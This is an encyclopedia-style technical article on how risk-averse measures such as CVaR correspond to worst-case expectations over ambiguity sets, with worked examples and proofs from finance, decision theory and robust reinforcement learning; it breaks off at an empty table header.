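# Duality between risk aversion and distributional robustness

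## Two ways to be cautious about an uncertain loss

The duality between risk aversion and distributional robustness is a group of results in probability theory and optimization that connect two kinds of caution. A risk-averse decision-maker trusts one probability distribution over the possible losses and gives extra weight to the large ones. A distributionally robust decision-maker is unsure of the distribution, so considers a set of candidates and judges each option by its expected loss under the worst of them. For a wide class of risk measures (rules that turn an uncertain loss into a single number), the two approaches give the same number, provided the set matches the risk measure. The results matter in finance, operations research and economics, and more recently in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error how to act over many steps.

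### A loss with four outcomes

A random loss X is a quantity that depends on how events turn out and that the decision-maker wants to keep small, such as money, hours of downtime or damaged parts. The reference distribution P gives each outcome its probability. P may come from data, from a simulator or from somebody's judgement. The expected loss, written E_P[X], is the sum of the losses, each multiplied by its probability. Take a loss with four possible values:

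| Loss | Probability under P | Contribution to the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 6.8 |

X causes no loss half the time, but its expected loss is 6.8, of which 5 comes from a 5% chance of losing 100. Someone who cares only about the expected loss would refuse to pay a fixed 9 to be rid of X. A cautious person might pay it, either because they accept the 5% but consider a loss of 100 more than a hundred times as bad as a loss of 1, or because they suspect that the 5% is wrong.

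### Risk and ambiguity

The distinction between these reasons goes back to Knight (1921), who proposed in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* to call uncertainty "risk" when people can measure it and "uncertainty" when they cannot. Most current writers call doubt about the distribution itself "ambiguity".

A thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 shows this difference in people's choices. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describes a version with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays 1. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single distribution supports both preferences, because the first requires the probability of black to be below 1/3 and the second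 requires it to be above 1/3. The second requirement follows because "red or yellow" wins exactly when the ball is not black.

Risk aversion does not explain the pattern either. Every bet pays 1 or nothing, so a person who trusts one distribution prefers the bet more likely to win, however risk-averse they are. The worst-case rule accounts for the pattern. If the urn may hold anything from 0 to 60 black balls, the worst-case probability of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black; it is 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule an axiomatic foundation in 1989.

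The urn is an easy example because its true contents must lie within the range considered. Most real problems come with no such guarantee. Formenti therefore adopts a three-part division from Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci. Under risk, the decision-maker works with one fully specified distribution. Under ambiguity, they assume that one distribution in a set is correct but do not know which. Under misspecification, the true distribution may lie outside the set. Ambiguity and misspecification can be hard to distinguish, and *Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021) acknowledges that the distinction "may appear artificial".

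The line does affect how much protection a worst case gives. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) show that a person who considers only the worst case over a set is neutral towards misspecification. That person guards against every distribution in the set but none outside it. The paper's alternative also admits distributions outside the set, with a penalty that grows with their distance from it.

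### Penalising the tail, or taking the worst expectation

The risk-averse procedure needs only P and a choice of what share of the worst outcomes to consider. Its best-known form is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean loss in the worst α share of the probability. With α = 0.5 in the example, the worst half consists of the losses 1, 10 and 100, whose probabilities add up to exactly 0.5. Their probability-weighted sum is 6.8, so their mean is 6.8 / 0.5 = 13.6. A person who uses this number pays the 9, because 9 is less than 13.6.

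The robust procedure needs an ambiguity set, the collection of distributions that the decision-maker will not rule out. Suppose the records are consistent with any probability between 2% and 10% for the loss of 100, with the probability of the outcome 0 adjusted to compensate. The expected loss then lies between 3.8 and 11.8. The cautious decision-maker uses 11.8, which is more than 9, and so also pays the 9.

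Operations researchers call the second procedure distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, set it beside the ordinary problem. Write X(x) for the loss that follows from a decision x, and U for the ambiguity set:

- ordinary problem: choose x to minimise E_P[X(x)];
- robust problem: choose x to minimise the largest value of E_Q[X(x)] over all Q in U.

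Kuhn and colleagues give a practical reason for the second form. An optimiser that searches many decisions under an estimated P tends to select one whose loss the estimate understates, so the decision performs worse in use than expected. This is called the optimizer's curse.

The size of U controls the degree of caution. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place DRO between two older methods. If U contains only P, the robust problem becomes the ordinary one, and the answer in the example is 6.8. If U contains every distribution over the four outcomes, only the worst outcome counts, and the answer is 100. In 1958, Herbert Scarf studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. This problem lies between the two extremes and is often regarded as the first DRO problem.

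Now let U contain every distribution that at most doubles the probability of each outcome under P. An imagined adversary picks the distribution in U with the largest expected loss. It doubles the probabilities of 1, 10 and 100 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, leaving the outcome 0 with zero probability. The expected loss is 0.6 + 3 + 10 = 13.6. No distribution in U gives a larger one, because every positive loss already has the highest probability U allows. The result equals the CVaR, although the CVaR calculation took P as correct. U also contains the distributions that the records left open, so a person who protects against 13.6 has accounted for that uncertainty, intentionally or not.

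The match extends far beyond this example. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to a 1999 theorem by Philippe Artzner and co-workers about coherent risk measures, which are the risk measures that satisfy four simple axioms. CVaR is one of them.

### Reweighting and its limit

The adversary in the example multiplied probabilities by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an outcome is under another distribution Q than under P. Mathematicians write this ratio as dQ/dP and also call it a density.

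A die makes this concrete. Under P the die is fair and each face has probability 1/6. Under Q it is loaded, so that six has probability 1/2 and each other face 1/10. The likelihood ratio is 3 for a six and 0.6 for every other face. Its average under P is (3 + 5 × 0.6) / 6 = 1, as it must be, since otherwise the new probabilities would not add up to one. With L for the likelihood ratio, the expected loss under Q is an average under P with altered weights:

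E_Q[X] = E_P[L · X].

If the loss is the number rolled, the average loss for the fair die is 3.5. For the loaded die, the formula gives (0.6 × 15 + 3 × 6) / 6 = 4.5, which matches a direct calculation. A single number can describe both kinds of caution because putting extra weight on bad outcomes under a trusted P gives the same result as taking an ordinary average under a worse distribution.

The identity requires Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that Q must give zero probability to any event that has zero probability under P. Suppose that somebody has swapped the die for one with a seven on it. P gives a seven probability zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero, so no likelihood ratio turns P into the true distribution. Q may, however, give zero probability to outcomes that are possible under P, as the adversary did with the outcome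 0.

In the four-outcome example, a distribution with a 1% chance of a loss of 1,000 violates absolute continuity. The expected loss cannot exceed 100, however the adversary reweights P. An estimated P can also leave out possible losses. If the probabilities in the table are correct and an analyst has only 20 independent records, the chance that none of them shows the loss of 100 is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36%. An analyst who uses the observed frequencies as P then gives that loss zero probability, and no reweighting can make it positive. Many standard measures of the distance between distributions impose the same limit. For example, the divergences that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use assign an infinite penalty to any Q that is not absolutely continuous with respect to the reference distribution.

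### Losses that build up over many steps

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of a multi-step decision problem. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a starting distribution, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state based only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may be random and may depend on everything that has happened so far. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions. The policy and the transition probabilities together determine a probability distribution over trajectories. Each trajectory has a total reward, usually with later rewards discounted, and the negative of this total is a random loss X. P is now the distribution over whole trajectories, and it depends on the policy.

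One of Grand-Clément's examples has a start state, a good state and a bad state. From the start, one action leads to the good state with probability p and to the bad state otherwise, while the other action reverses these probabilities. Both states lead back to the start, and only the good state earns a reward. If p is 0.8 in the simulator but 0.2 in reality, the policy that is best in the simulator always picks the worse action.

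### Signs and levels in the literature

Here X is a loss, so larger is worse, and α is the fraction of probability in the bad tail, so a smaller α means more caution. Papers differ on both conventions. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) and *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) are standard references for CVaR, which Acerbi and Tasche call expected shortfall. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding definitions appear in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) and *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025).

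| Source | Random quantity | Worst 5% of cases | CVaR when prospects worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | loss | β = 0.95 | rises |
| Acerbi and Tasche | profit, with a minus sign in front of the tail mean | α = 0.05 | rises |
| Chow and colleagues | cost | α = 0.05 | rises |
| Foffano and colleagues | return | α = 0.05 | falls |

Misreading the level can change the result greatly. In the four-outcome example, the mean of the worst 5% is 100, but a reader who mistakes Rockafellar and Uryasev's 0.95 for a tail fraction would compute 6.8 / 0.95, or about 7.2, which reflects almost no caution. Readers can't rely on the letter α to identify the level, since Rockafellar and Uryasev use it for a loss threshold, not a probability.

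Chow and colleagues describe value-at-risk, the loss at which the tail begins, as the 1 − α quantile, but their formula gives the α quantile. At α = 0.05, value-at-risk in the example is 10 by the description and 0 by the formula. Their definition of CVaR is correct. The safest way to check any paper is to apply its formula to a small example like this one.

### From equal numbers to a claim about robustness

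Chow and colleagues prove that the CVaR of the total cost in an MDP equals the expected cost under the worst-case changes to the transition probabilities, where an adversary has a limited budget of changes to spread over the trajectory. They conclude that "being risk sensitive is equivalent to being robust against model perturbations". Foffano and colleagues make a slightly stronger claim, that optimising CVaR in reinforcement learning "introduces robustness to model misspecification". This is a strong claim in Hansen and Marinacci's terms, because misspecification includes cases where the true model lies outside the set, and the adversary behind CVaR can only reweight trajectories that P already allows.

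A risk-averse system's robustness to errors in its model depends on whether the true distribution lies inside the ambiguity set that the risk measure implies. In the three-state example, the set for the chosen α would have to reach from p = 0.8 to p = 0.2. This protection does not extend to errors in the reward, because the identity E_Q[X] = E_P[L · X] changes the probabilities but leaves X the same. If the designers of the three-state system attached the reward to the wrong state, the system would steer towards the state they wanted it to avoid, even if every probability in its model were correct.

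## Finding the ambiguity set behind a coherent risk measure

Every coherent risk measure on finitely many outcomes corresponds to exactly one closed, convex ambiguity set, and anyone who can evaluate the measure can work out the set. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues introduced the term "coherent" in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), a study of how exchanges and regulators decide how much money a trader must hold against a position. There, the risk measure assigns to each loss X an amount of capital, ρ(X). If ρ(X) is zero or less, the position is already acceptable. Otherwise, ρ(X) is the smallest amount the trader must add to make it acceptable.

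### The four axioms

| Axiom | Condition, for all losses X and Y | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if X ≤ Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | variance |
| Translation invariance | ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for every constant c | expected positive part, E_P[max(X, 0)] |
| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | value-at-risk |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(tX) = t · ρ(X) for every t ≥ 0 | entropic risk measure, log E_P[exp(X)] |

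Monotonicity means that a loss which is at least as large in every outcome must count as at least as risky. Variance violates this because a sure loss of 100 has variance 0, while a coin toss between losing 0 and losing 1 has variance 0.25. Adding the expected loss to the standard deviation gives a measure that can still violate monotonicity. For example, a free lottery ticket that wins 10 with probability 0.1 is a loss of −10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. This loss has mean −1 and standard deviation 3, so its measured risk is 2. Having no ticket has a risk of 0, so the ticket counts as riskier even though it can never lose money.

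Translation invariance means that a sure extra cost of c raises the risk by exactly c, which allows ρ(X) to be a sum of money. The expected positive part of the loss, a rule that Föllmer and Weber (2015) trace to an actuarial work of 1868 in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, does not have this property. For the four-outcome loss of the previous section (0, 1, 10 or 100), the rule gives 6.8. If the holder receives 10 in advance, only the largest loss stays above zero, at 90, and the rule gives 0.05 × 90 = 4.5. The measured risk therefore falls by 2.3, whereas translation invariance requires it to fall by 10.

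Subadditivity means that the risk of two losses combined is at most the sum of their separate risks. Suppose two machines each have a 3% chance of breaking down, independently of each other, and a breakdown costs 100. At tail fraction α = 0.05, the value-at-risk of each machine is 0, because its chance of breaking down is below 5%. The chance of at least one breakdown is 5.91%, so the value-at-risk of the pair is 100. A firm that had to hold capital equal to value-at-risk could avoid holding any by putting each machine in its own subsidiary. The CVaR at the same level is 60 for each machine and 101.8 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 120.

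Positive homogeneity means that risk grows in proportion to size, so changing the currency makes no difference. The entropic measure of a coin toss between losing 0 and losing 1 is 0.62, but with ten times the stakes it is 9.31, not 6.2. The entropic measure is therefore not subadditive either, since the risk of ten copies of the same bet together exceeds the sum of their separate risks. It is convex, meaning that the risk of a mixture of two losses is at most the same mixture of their risks. As Föllmer and Weber note, a monotone and translation-invariant rule that has any two of convexity, subadditivity and positive homogeneity also has the third.

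### The representation theorem and its proof

Suppose that there are n possible outcomes. Then ρ satisfies the four axioms exactly when there is a non-empty, closed and convex set U of probability distributions with

ρ(X) = the largest value of E_Q[X] over all Q in U, for every loss X.

Here "convex" means that U contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it contains its boundary.

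The easy direction is to show that the worst-case expectation ρ over a set U satisfies the axioms. If X ≤ Y in every outcome, then E_Q[X] ≤ E_Q[Y] for each Q in U, so ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). Adding c to the loss adds c to every expectation, because the probabilities in Q sum to 1, and multiplying the loss by t ≥ 0 multiplies every expectation by t, so ρ changes in the same way. For subadditivity, suppose Q is the worst distribution for X + Y. Then ρ(X + Y) = E_Q[X] + E_Q[Y] ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), because neither expectation can exceed the worst case for its own loss. Those worst cases may occur under different distributions, while ρ(X + Y) uses the same Q for both losses.

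The hard direction is to start with a rule ρ that satisfies the axioms and find the ambiguity set. *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* (Föllmer and Schied, 2002) proves a more general result using a separating hyperplane. In the coherent case, the argument goes as follows.

1. Let U contain every distribution Q with E_Q[X] ≤ ρ(X) for all losses X. By this definition, no expectation over U exceeds ρ. It remains to show that some Q in U reaches ρ(Y) for any given loss Y.
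2. Let A be the set of acceptable losses, those with ρ(X) ≤ 0. Subadditivity and positive homogeneity make A a convex cone: sums and positive multiples of acceptable losses are acceptable. A is also closed, because monotonicity and translation invariance prevent ρ from changing by more than the largest change in the loss.
3. Take any number m below ρ(Y). By translation invariance, ρ(Y − m) = ρ(Y) − m > 0, so the loss Y − m lies outside A.
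4. A hyperplane can always separate a closed convex set from a point outside it. There are therefore weights w_1, …, w_n and a bound b such that the weighted sum of the losses is at most b for everything in A and greater than b for Y − m. Because A is a cone, b can be 0. If any acceptable loss had a positive weighted sum, its multiples would exceed every bound.
5. No weight is negative. A gain of 1 in outcome i and nothing elsewhere is acceptable by monotonicity, and its weighted sum is −w_i, which must be at most 0. The weights are not all zero either, because the sum for Y − m is positive. Dividing them by their total turns them into a probability distribution Q.
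6. For every X, the loss X − ρ(X) is acceptable, so E_Q[X] ≤ ρ(X) and Q belongs to U. The sum for Y − m is positive, so E_Q[Y] > m.

Since m can be as close to ρ(Y) as we like, the expectations over U come arbitrarily close to ρ(Y). U is closed and bounded, so one of these expectations equals ρ(Y).

*On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (Ang, Sun and Yao, 2018) matches monotonicity to non-negative weights, and the condition ρ(c) = c to weights that total 1. The rules that failed earlier illustrate this. Expected loss plus standard deviation is also a maximum of weighted sums, but for the lottery ticket the maximising weights are −0.2 for winning and 1.2 for not winning, which do not form a probability distribution. The expected positive part has non-negative weights, but their total can be anything from 0 to 1. Value-at-risk is not a maximum of weighted sums, because every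 such maximum is subadditive and value-at-risk is not.

### Recovering the set from the measure

Step 1 of the proof can also be used to find the ambiguity set. Each loss X gives one inequality, E_Q[X] ≤ ρ(X), and the set consists of the distributions Q that satisfy all of them.

With two outcomes, two inequalities are enough. Suppose that a farm expects a wet season with probability 0.2 and a dry one with probability 0.8, and measures risk as the expected loss plus the average excess over it:

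ρ(X) = E_P[X] + E_P[max(X − E_P[X], 0)].

This rule is coherent, though its formula uses only the distribution P. For a loss of 1 in a wet season, the expected loss is 0.2 and the average excess is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so ρ = 0.36 and no Q in the set gives a wet season a probability above 0.36. For a gain of 1 in a wet season, which is a loss of −1, the expected loss is −0.2 and the average excess is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so ρ = −0.04 and no Q in the set gives a wet season a probability below 0.04. The set therefore consists of every Q that gives a wet season a probability between 0.04 and 0.36, inclusive.

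The result also holds for a third loss. If a crop loses 50 in a wet season and 10 in a dry one, the formula gives 18 + 6.4 = 24.4, which equals the worst expectation over the interval, 0.36 × 50 + 0.64 × 10.

With three or more outcomes, limits on the probability of each event may not determine the set, so the recipe uses every loss. For example, let U consist of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and all mixtures of the two. The distribution (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) stays within the highest and lowest probability that U allows for each event, but it is not in U because every member of U gives the first two outcomes equal probability. A loss of 1 in the first outcome, −1 in the second and 0 in the third detects the difference, since its expectation is 0 under every member of U and 0.2 under (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

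The same idea proves that the set is unique. Suppose that two closed convex sets differ, and that Q belongs to the first but not to the second. A hyperplane separates Q from the second set, and its coefficients, one for each outcome, define a loss. The expectation of this loss is greater under Q than under any distribution in the second set, so the two sets give different values of ρ.

The ambiguity set is unique only among closed convex sets. A farmer who considers only two forecasts, a 4% and a 36% chance of a wet season, gets the same ρ as one who also considers every probability in between, because an expectation over that interval of probabilities is largest at one of its ends. We therefore cannot tell from ρ which models someone considered before adding mixtures of them.

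Larger sets give larger risk measures. Ang and colleagues show that taking the larger of two coherent measures corresponds to combining their sets and adding all mixtures. Intersecting the sets is less simple, because the smaller of two coherent measures may not be convex. The measure for the intersection is the lowest total risk obtained by splitting the loss into two parts and applying one measure to each (strictly, the closure of the function this defines). This works only if the sets overlap. Suppose one adviser puts the probability of a wet season between 0.1 and 0.2, and another puts it between 0.5 and 0.6. A loss of zero can be split into "lose t if wet" and "gain t if wet". The losing part has a risk of 0.2t under the first adviser's measure, and the winning part has a risk of −0.5t under the second's, so the total is −0.3t, which falls without limit as t grows.

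### Infinitely many outcomes

The proof for finitely many outcomes used the fact that the acceptable losses form a closed set. With infinitely many outcomes, this set may not be closed in the sense the proof needs, and a measure that satisfies all four axioms may then not equal the worst-case expected loss over any set of ordinary distributions.

Let the outcomes be 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let ρ(X) be the limit superior of the losses, the largest level they keep returning to arbitrarily far along the list. This rule satisfies the four axioms. For every n, a loss of 1 on the first n outcomes and 0 afterwards has risk 0, so any Q in the set would have to give those n outcomes probability zero. An ordinary probability distribution can't do that, but a "finitely additive" one can, because its probabilities add up over finitely many events but not necessarily over infinitely many.

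The Fatou property excludes such cases. It requires that if losses X_n stay within fixed bounds and converge to X in probability, then ρ(X) does not exceed the lower limit of ρ(X_n). The example violates it because the losses converge to a sure loss of 1, whose risk is 1, while every ρ(X_n) is 0. Föllmer and Schied prove that, for bounded losses, a monotone, translation-invariant and convex measure has a representation by distributions absolutely continuous with respect to P exactly when it has the Fatou property. Föllmer and Weber report that measures that depend only on the distribution of the loss have the property automatically if P has no atoms (events of positive probability that cannot be split into two events of positive probability).

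Even then, there may be no worst distribution, in which case ρ(X) is a supremum but not a maximum. For example, suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 under P, and U contains every distribution absolutely continuous with respect to P. The expectation of X under distributions in U can be arbitrarily close to 1 but never equals 1.

### Replacing the hard set with a penalty

Positive homogeneity is the most disputed axiom. It implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable at a million times the size, which Föllmer and Weber call "questionable from a financial point of view". A very large holding can be hard to sell, for instance, so its risk may grow faster than its size. Föllmer and Schied therefore replace subadditivity and positive homogeneity with convexity and call the result a convex measure of risk. David Heath, and separately Marco Frittelli and Emanuela Rosazza Gianin, proposed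 this extension at about the same time.

The representation now covers all distributions and charges the adversary for each one:

ρ(X) = the largest value of E_Q[X] − a(Q) over all Q.

The penalty a(Q) may be infinite. Several penalties can produce the same ρ, and the smallest of them is

a(Q) = the largest value of E_Q[X] − ρ(X) over all losses X.

The proof is nearly the same as the one above. Without positive homogeneity, the acceptable losses no longer form a cone, so the bound b in step 4 need not be zero. After the weights are scaled to total 1, b becomes the penalty a(Q). Coherent measures are a special case. For these, if E_Q[X] exceeds ρ(X) for some X, multiplying X by a large t makes the excess arbitrarily large, so a(Q) is infinite. Otherwise, a(Q) is 0. The ambiguity set consists of the distributions with penalty 0.

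For the entropic measure, the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In the coin toss between losing 0 and losing 1, the adversary raises the probability of losing 1 from 0.5 to 0.73. The expected loss of 0.73 minus a penalty of 0.11 gives a risk of 0.62. With ten times the stakes, the adversary raises the probability of the larger loss to 0.99995, and subtracting a penalty of 0.69 gives a risk of 9.31. Under a coherent measure, the same distribution would be worst at both scales.

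This changes what protection means. With a hard set, ρ(X) limits the expected loss only for distributions inside the set. With a penalty, rearranging the formula gives

E_Q[X] ≤ ρ(X) + a(Q) for every Q,

so the guarantee weakens gradually as the penalty rises. It disappears where the penalty is infinite, as the entropic penalty is for every Q that is not absolutely continuous with respect to P.

A penalty can also arise without anyone choosing it. Suppose a firm measures risk coherently but can offset its losses by trading in other assets. Föllmer and Weber point out that if the firm can trade only a limited amount, the risk that remains after the best available trade is in general convex but no longer coherent, because doubling the position does not double the permitted hedge.

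### Huber's upper expectations and the maxmin rule

The theorem predates the terminology of risk measures. Ang and colleagues credit it to Peter Huber's 1981 book on robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when some data do not follow the assumed model. Huber studied "upper expectations", the largest expected value over a set of distributions, and characterised them for finitely many outcomes by conditions equivalent to the four axioms. His sets described ways data might depart from a statistical model and were unrelated to capital.

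Economists reached the same mathematics from preferences. The starting point of Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, is a person's ranking of "acts", where an act assigns to each state of the world a lottery over final results. Besides technical conditions such as continuity, they impose three that carry the weight:

- Monotonicity: if one act gives a result at least as good as another's in every state, the person ranks it at least as high.
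- Certainty independence: mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state.
- Uncertainty aversion: if a person is indifferent between two acts, they rank any mixture of the two at least as high as either.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that such a person behaves as if they had a utility function u and a closed convex set of distributions, and ranked acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. Unless the person is indifferent between all acts, their choices determine the set uniquely. The proof uses a functional that has the properties of a coherent risk measure, up to sign. Certainty independence gives translation invariance and positive homogeneity, and uncertainty aversion gives subadditivity.

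The risk-measure axioms take losses in fixed units as given and require ρ(c) = c, so a sure loss of 100 is exactly a hundred times as bad as a sure loss of 1. Gilboa and Schmeidler instead derive the utility function u from the ranking and allow it to be nonlinear. A person with a single distribution and a concave u is risk-averse in the textbook sense, without any ambiguity. An example is someone who pays 9 to avoid the four-outcome loss because losing 100 would ruin them. A coherent measure cannot represent this reason separately, so its user would first have to convert losses into units of disutility.

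Uncertainty aversion also shows something about choice that is hard to see from subadditivity. In Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a worst-case probability of winning of 0. Suppose a coin toss after the draw decides which of these bets counts. The chance of winning is now half of 60/90, or 1/3, whatever the urn contains. Föllmer and Weber use a similar coin toss to show how a mixture replaces unknown probabilities with known ones. The coin matters because putting half the stake on each colour instead would also reduce the spread of the payoffs, which a person might like out of ordinary risk aversion.

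In 2006 Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini weakened certainty independence. Under their axiom, when two acts are each mixed with the same constant act, changing the constant act cannot reverse their ranking, but changing the proportion of the mixture can. The result is the penalty form of Föllmer and Schied, applied to utilities. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren gave axioms for the maxmin rule that do not require the outcomes of acts to be lotteries.

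None of these axioms requires the set to contain the true distribution. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive their set entirely from a person's choices, and a risk measure's formula alone determines the set behind it. The farm's interval from 0.04 to 0.36, for example, follows from adding the average excess to the mean and uses no weather records.

### Choosing between decisions

When X(x) is the loss from a decision x, the theorem applies to each decision separately. Minimising ρ(X(x)) over x therefore gives the same best decisions and the same value as minimising the worst expected loss over U. Ang and colleagues use this to treat the worst-case objective of distributionally robust optimization as a risk measure of the cost.

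The set stays fixed while x varies, but the worst distribution inside it does not. Suppose that the farm can plant crop A, crop B or any combination of them:

| Planting | Loss if wet | Loss if dry | Expected loss under P | ρ | Worst probability of a wet season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all A | 50 | 10 | 18 | 24.4 | 0.36 |
| all B | 10 | 30 | 26 | 29.2 | 0.04 |
| one third A, two thirds B | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 | any in the interval |

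A farmer who trusts P plants only A. The risk-averse farmer and the robust farmer both choose the combination in the last row, which has the smallest ρ of all possible combinations.

The worst distribution depends on the decision, so finding it once and then optimising against it can lead to a poor choice. The worst distribution for crop A makes a wet season 36% likely, and under it crop B has a lower expected loss than crop A, 22.8 compared with 24.4. But the worst distribution for crop B makes a dry season more likely and raises its expected loss to 29.2, the highest worst-case expected loss of any planting in the table.

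The robust planting is optimal against one distribution in the set, the one that gives a wet season probability 1/3. Minimax theorems guarantee that such a distribution exists when the loss is convex in the decision and both the set of decisions and the ambiguity set are convex and compact. Knowing this distribution is not enough to find the robust planting, because every combination of the two crops has the same expected loss under it, 23.3.

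## Computing CVaR as a worst case over bounded likelihood ratios

CVaR at tail fraction α equals the largest expected loss over all distributions whose likelihood ratio to P is at most 1/α. The earlier example illustrated this at α = 0.5 with a loss of 0, 1, 10 or 100, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. In that case, the worst half of the probability consists of exactly the three nonzero losses. At most levels, the tail includes only part of one outcome's probability, so the definition of CVaR must specify how much of it to count.

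### When the tail cuts through an outcome

At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of the probability includes the whole 5% chance of losing 100. The other 5% has to come from the loss of 10, which has probability 15%, so only a third of that outcome counts:

CVaR = (0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.1 = 55.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) introduced this splitting in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* to extend CVaR to losses with discrete values. Their α is the confidence level, so their α = 0.9 corresponds to α = 0.1 here. The edge of the tail is the value-at-risk (VaR), the smallest number w for which the chance of a loss above w is at most α. In this example, the VaR is 10.

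Without splitting, the tail can be averaged in two ways, and neither gives the same number as splitting. The mean of the losses strictly above 10 is 100, and the mean of the losses of 10 or more is 6.5 / 0.2 = 32.5. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that neither rule is coherent. For example, the two machines of the previous section each have a 3% chance of a breakdown that costs 100. At α = 0.05 the VaR of one machine is 0, so the mean of all losses at or above VaR is the expected loss, 3. For the pair, VaR is 100 and the same rule gives 101.5, far more than the sum of the separate values, 6. Code that averages every sample at or beyond the quantile applies this rule, so it isn't coherent either.

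CVaR is also the average of VaR over all tail fractions between 0 and α, so some authors prefer the name "average value-at-risk". Rockafellar (2007) credits this formula to Carlo Acerbi in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*. In the example, VaR is 100 for tail fractions below 0.05 and 10 for those from 0.05 to 0.1, so the average is again 55.

### A minimum over one number

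The formula most used in computation needs neither sorting nor splitting:

CVaR = the smallest value, over all numbers w, of w + E_P[(X − w)+] / α.

Here (X − w)+ is the excess of the loss over w, or zero if there is none. We can think of w as money set aside regardless of the loss, with a charge of 1/α for every unit of loss beyond it. Setting aside one more unit costs 1 and saves about P(X > w)/α on average. This lowers the total as long as P(X > w) is greater than α, so the minimum is at w = VaR.

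At α = 0.1 the expression equals 68 for w = 0, 64 for w = 1, 55 for w = 10 and 100 for w = 100. The minimum is 10 + 10 × 0.05 × 90 = 55, at w = 10. The formula doesn't require splitting the outcome that straddles the edge of the worst 10%, because that outcome has no excess over w = 10.

Rockafellar and Uryasev first proved the formula in 1999 for continuous losses, and their 2002 paper removed that restriction. More than one w can attain the minimum. At α = 0.05, every w from 10 to 100 gives the minimum value of 100, and VaR is the smallest such w, 10. A solver may return any w in that range, so the w it returns may not be VaR.

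### The adversary's linear programme

Let the outcomes have losses x_i and probabilities p_i. An adversary limited to likelihood ratios of at most 1/α chooses new probabilities q_i to

maximise Σ q_i x_i, subject to Σ q_i = 1 and 0 ≤ q_i ≤ p_i / α.

This is a linear programme, and every linear programme has a dual that puts a price on each constraint. Let w be the price of the requirement that the probabilities total 1, and let u_i ≥ 0 be the price of the cap on outcome i. The dual is to

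minimise w + Σ (p_i / α) u_i, subject to w + u_i ≥ x_i for every i.

For any given w, the smallest permitted u_i is (x_i − w)+, and substituting it gives the expression in the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. The adversary's programme has an optimal solution because q = p satisfies the constraints and no q_i can exceed 1, so the two programmes have the same optimal value. CVaR is therefore the worst expected loss under the cap.

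The multiplier w is what the adversary would gain per unit of extra probability. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) treats a variant in which the total probability may differ from 1 by up to ε, which adds |w|ε to the expression to minimise. In the example, the adversary would put an extra ε of probability on the loss of 10, adding 10ε.

One direction of the proof needs no theorem about linear programmes, and it also identifies the worst distribution. For every permitted q and every w,

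Σ q_i x_i = w + Σ q_i (x_i − w) ≤ w + Σ q_i (x_i − w)+ ≤ w + Σ (p_i / α)(x_i − w)+.

Both inequalities become equalities when q assigns no probability to losses below w and the full cap to every loss above w. An adversary can construct this q greedily by starting from the largest loss and multiplying each probability by 1/α until the total reaches 1. At α = 0.1, the probability of losing 100 rises from 0.05 to 0.5. The cap would allow the probability of losing 10 to rise to 1.5, but only 0.5 is left to assign. The expected loss is therefore 50 + 5 = 55.

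Ang and colleagues use the same inequalities when there are infinitely many outcomes. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020) states the adversary's problem as choosing the part of P, with total probability α, that has the largest possible loss, and dividing that loss by α. That part is the tail, so the result is the tail average.

### From the mean to the largest loss

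| α | Cap 1/α | Worst probabilities of 0, 1, 10, 100 | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
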